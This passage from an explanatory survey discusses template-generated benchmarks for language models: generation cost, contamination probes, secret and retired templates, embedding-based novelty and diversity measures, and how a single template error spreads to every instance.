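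Generating and checking the questions takes almost no effort, but the test measures something different from ordinary mathematical ability. With 64 examples, the mathematics-specialised version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 20.4%, while the general version scored 34.7%. Some questions may also have more than one defensible answer. If the only example is 4 + 4 = 16, the plus sign might mean multiplication, or the rule might be to add 8 to the usual sum. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that questions can remain ambiguous even with many examples.

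### Building the solution first

A generator can also create a new solution structure for each problem, as DyVal and iGSM do with arithmetic. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) extends this to machine learning and finance. A language model reads a textbook chapter and plans a solution as a network of intermediate results, each derived from earlier ones by a method in the chapter. It then writes a multiple-choice question to fit that solution. A second model checks every step, which is easier than solving the question from scratch.

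The system produced 1,854 questions for $515, or about 28 cents each. Two experts spent 118 hours checking samples of them, an average of 24 minutes per question. In random samples, they found wrong answers for 3 of 100 machine-learning questions and none of 102 finance questions. The personal finance result is less certain, because finding no errors in a sample of 22 questions is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 13%.

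To test for contamination, Islam and colleagues hid one of the wrong answer options and had three leading models guess it. The models guessed correctly much less often on the new questions than on older benchmarks, but they sometimes succeeded. The new questions were too recent to have been memorised, so Islam and colleagues suspect a pattern in the options. If the visible options were 12, 24 and 48, for example, 96 would be a reasonable guess. A model could learn such a pattern from the generator, as with RAVEN's answer options. Correct guesses on older benchmarks are therefore not all signs of contamination.

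Shared habits could also come from how the benchmark was made. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the questions, Claude Opus 4.6 checked them, and both models were later tested on them. They may find questions they helped make unusually easy, even without having trained on them.

### Keeping templates secret and retiring them

Outsiders cannot train on templates they cannot see. A presentation at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, makes this argument for private, continually changing benchmarks, and describes contamination as "impossible by design" if a model has never seen the test.

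However, testing a model means sending it the questions, and if it runs on its developer's computers, the developer could keep them. If a generator picks among 100 secret templates at random with equal probability, it takes about 520 questions on average to reveal them all, as with Skill-Mix's 100 topics, and a single test of 1,000 questions almost certainly will. A person could then work out most of a template's slots from one or two instances. The test-maker has to trust the developer, run the model on other computers, or retire the templates after use.

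Retiring templates takes a lot of work, because people have to write and check the replacements. Islam and colleagues' experts needed 24 minutes per question. At that rate, checking 100 new templates would take 40 hours for every round of testing. Keeping templates secret also makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes. Publishing retired templates partly solves this, because other researchers can then inspect them, but only after the scores are out.

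Releasing some templates and keeping others also makes the comparison with held-out templates possible, but it requires many templates. With 100 published and 100 held-out templates like those Enevoldsen and colleagues measured, the comparison could reliably detect only gaps of about 9 points or more, unless a control model were used to remove some of the variation in difficulty.

If the people who wrote a benchmark's published templates retire them and write replacements in the same way, a model trained on the old templates may do well on the new ones too.

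### Measuring novelty

*InfoSynth* (Garg, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure the novelty and diversity of new problems without testing any models. A program turns the text of each problem into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar texts end up close together. Novelty is how far the new problems lie from the old ones, and diversity is how widely the new problems spread out.

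The novelty measure is an estimate of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way of comparing two probability distributions. For n old problems and m new ones in d dimensions, it is:

> novelty ≈ (d/m) × the sum of log(ν/ρ) + log(n/(m − 1))

For each new problem, ν is the distance to a nearby old problem and ρ is the distance to a nearby new one. Garg and colleagues usually take the fourth nearest of each. If ν is always twice ρ, and the two sets are large and equal in size, novelty in ten dimensions is about 10 × log 2, or 6.9. Diversity is an estimate of entropy, which is high when problems are far from their neighbours.

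A collection can have high novelty but little variety. A thousand instances of one unfamiliar template would lie close together and far from everything else, so ρ would be small and novelty high. The lack of variety would show up only in a low diversity score, so a test-maker needs to measure both novelty and diversity.

Garg and colleagues used these ideas to generate Python exercises from existing ones. GPT-4o either combines several seed problems or changes one to make it easier, harder or about as hard. For example, it turned an exercise about adding up the numbers in a list into one where the list can contain other lists. It then writes a solution and tests, runs them, and corrects its mistakes over several rounds. Some versions of the method also keep only the two least similar of every three new problems.

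People checked 100 exercises from each of six collections and found 96 to 98% fully correct. Each collection took 13 to 27 hours of human work and started with about 1,000 generated problems. Judging by the published scores, only 163 to 570 of these survived filtering. GPT-4o had to solve the problems it generated, and the program discarded any without a working solution. Because GPT-4o was more likely to fail on unfamiliar problems, this filtering also made the collections less novel.

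Keeping the least similar problems increased diversity but made the exercises easier. The effect on novelty is unclear because the text reports an increase and the chart captions report a decrease.

Garg and colleagues say that their work does not directly address contamination, and they did not train a model on the exercises to test how far the gains would extend. Their measure also compares the wording of problems, not their solutions. If Maya keeps some pencils for herself before sharing the rest, the wording hardly changes but the old formula fails. A story about pirates dividing chests of coins would look much more novel by this measure, although multiplying and dividing would still solve it. Measuring the distance between solution steps would be more relevant to template memorisation.

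### One mistake in every instance

Errors in a template carry over to its instances, so generating more instances adds more errors without reducing their share. If 3 out of 100 templates have a wrong answer formula, about 30,000 of a million instances have wrong answers.

Some template errors affect only certain values, which makes them harder to find. If 5% of a template's instances are faulty, someone who reads ten random instances has a 40% chance of seeing a faulty one. They would have to read 59 to raise that chance to 95%. Checking the permitted values with a second, independently written program would usually take less work than reading that many.

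Automatic grading can hide such errors. In PARAMETR-Bench, the generator produces both the data and the grading criteria, so the two always match. However, Theiner warns that any bug in the generator carries over to every criterion. An agent that analysed the data correctly would then lose marks, and the same would happen with a new random seed.

Errors can also distort comparisons between published and withheld problems. Suppose the pencil template's formula wrongly counts the buyer among the children. For Omar's 5 boxes of 12 marbles and 4 children, it gives 5 × 12 ÷ 5 = 12, when the right answer is 15. A model that does the arithmetic correctly is marked wrong, while one that has learned the template from the generator's output is marked right. The second model would make the same error on fresh instances, which would show that it had learned the faulty formula.
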